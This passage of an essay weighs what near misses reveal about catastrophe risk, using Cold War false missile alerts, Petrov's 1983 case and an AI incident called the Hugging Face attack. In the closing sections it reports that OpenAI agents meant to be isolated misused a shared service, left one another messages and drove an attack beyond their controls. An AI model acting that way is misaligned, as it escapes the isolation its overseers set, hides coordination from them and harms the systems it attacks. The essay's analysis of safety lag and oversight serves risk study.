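The delay was longer in a case in Australia, where the government learned in September 2026 that a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. The delay of at least two months includes the time taken both to discover the access and to inform the government.

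### What near misses can and cannot measure

These cases show that events can move too fast for the people responsible for stopping them to respond. To estimate the rate of catastrophe from near misses, we would also need to know how many there have been, including unrecorded ones, and how likely each was to end in disaster. If the near misses were independent, we could calculate the chance of at least one disaster with the same formula used for draws from Bostrom's urn.

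| Number of near misses | Chance of a disaster at 1% each | Chance of a disaster at 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | Almost 100% |

The same ten events could therefore mean that the world was fairly safe or very lucky. The second row gives the result if the ten recorded events were only a fifth of the total.

The absence of a disaster is some evidence that the risk of disaster in each near miss was 1 percent rather than 20 percent. Ten escapes in a row have a 90 percent chance of happening if the risk is 1 percent each time, but only an 11 percent chance if it is 20 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be 89 percent confident in the lower one. But ten escapes have a 99 percent chance if the risk is 0.1 percent, so the record barely helps to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk.

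The count is also uncertain. The National Security Archive's 2012 documents revealed a false alert on 28 May 1980 that was previously unknown to the public. A later collection from the Archive adds others, including one on 3 October 1979, when a radar station in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile and officers held an emergency conference call. Blair wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without leading to any alert. Much less is public about the Soviet side. For AI, METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training records for earlier incidents like the July attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without such a search, nobody outside the company can tell how unusual the attack was.

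Forgotten near misses were probably milder on average than famous ones. Most false alerts ended before anyone notified a national security adviser, so multiplying the danger of the 1979 alarm by the number of all false alerts would overstate the total danger.

The chance that a given alarm would end in war is even harder to estimate. Engineers can judge reactor faults using models of power stations, but nobody has a comparable model of how a president would respond to a report of 2,200 incoming missiles. That chance also depends on circumstances unrelated to the fault. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Soviet tests sometimes set off alerts by themselves. A memo published by the National Security Archive describes an alert one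 14 March, when two missiles were launched from the Kuril Islands and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A conference call about the alert ended after five minutes, once officers had established that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

### Luck or working safeguards

According to an Arms Control Association essay on the Cold War alarms, "we were lucky". By contrast, Defence Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter in 1980 to expect more false alerts, but told him that the people who read the data were a safeguard and that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

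For the American alarms, Brown had a reasonable case. Within minutes, satellites and radars that did not depend on the faulty computer showed no attack, and officers checked them before doing anything irreversible. Even if Brzezinski had made his call, Carter would still have had to believe the warning and give an order. The chance that several independent checks all fail together can be very small. If three such checks each miss one false alarm in ten, all three will miss the same alarm one time in a thousand.

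But the checks work only if leaders wait for them. Blair argues that the safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. An officer under such a plan has to weigh the risk of acting on a false alarm against the risk of losing the missiles on the ground. In a crisis, several checks could also fail together because everyone involved would already expect an attack.

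Sagan's main complaint is that officials learned too little. He argues that they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the way the organization had designed its command system. The GAO's findings support him. It had warned the Air Force about serious problems with NORAD's new computers and recommended a redesign. The GAO reports that the Air Force accepted the deficient system anyway in September 1979, two months before the first of these alarms. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

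In 1983 the outcome depended more on one person. An officer who trusted the new satellites more than Petrov did might have passed the warning on as genuine. His superiors could still have waited for radar, so we can't conclude that Petrov alone prevented a war. But many of them feared an American attack that year.

Both readings can be true of the same event, since a safeguard can work and still leave very little margin. If people mostly escaped through luck, each new alarm is about as dangerous as the last, but if they learn from every near miss, the danger should fall. NORAD did react more calmly in June 1980 than in November 1979. OpenAI's experience is less encouraging, because its staff treated the trouble of early July as a technical fault, repaired it, and had a much larger incident within a week. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators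 calls that incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it may be the last one people get.

### Fast events and fast progress

For dangers of this kind, the number of catastrophes per year is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{catastrophes per year} = \text{dangerous events per year} \times \text{chance that people fail to stop one}$$

The speed of an event affects how well people can respond to it. A missile that arrives in eight minutes is harder to respond to properly than one that arrives in thirty, whether engineers designed it last year or half a century ago. This speed is different from the speed of technological progress, which here means how quickly new kinds of dangerous event appear.

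The alarms of 1979 and 1983 and the crash of 2010 mostly show the danger of fast events rather than of fast technological change. The danger from the missiles was a state risk, because even if all technological progress had stopped in 1980, they would have stayed just as fast and the president would still have had a few minutes to decide.

Technological progress both lengthened and shortened the time available to respond. In the early 1960s, American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Satellites later increased this to 25 to 30 minutes. Submarines near the coast cut it to between three and seven minutes, and the Pershing II similarly shortened the warning time for Soviet leaders. NORAD's computers were a problem partly because they were upgraded slowly. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* describes an upgrade that began in 1968, was still unfinished in 1981 and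 relied on inadequate machines.

Only the Hugging Face case is directly connected to the speed of progress. On 11 June, according to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training the unusually persistent model that drove most of the attack, which started exactly a month later. The case is an example of the safety lag, because OpenAI had built its controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, and the agents turned out to be capable of more.

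Even in this case, slower progress might not have prevented the attack. Agents had been misusing the shared service since May, and most of the remedies OpenAI announced in August, such as stricter network isolation and someone on call at night, already existed. An extra month before the attack would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had used it to ask why agents that were supposed to be isolated were leaving one another messages.
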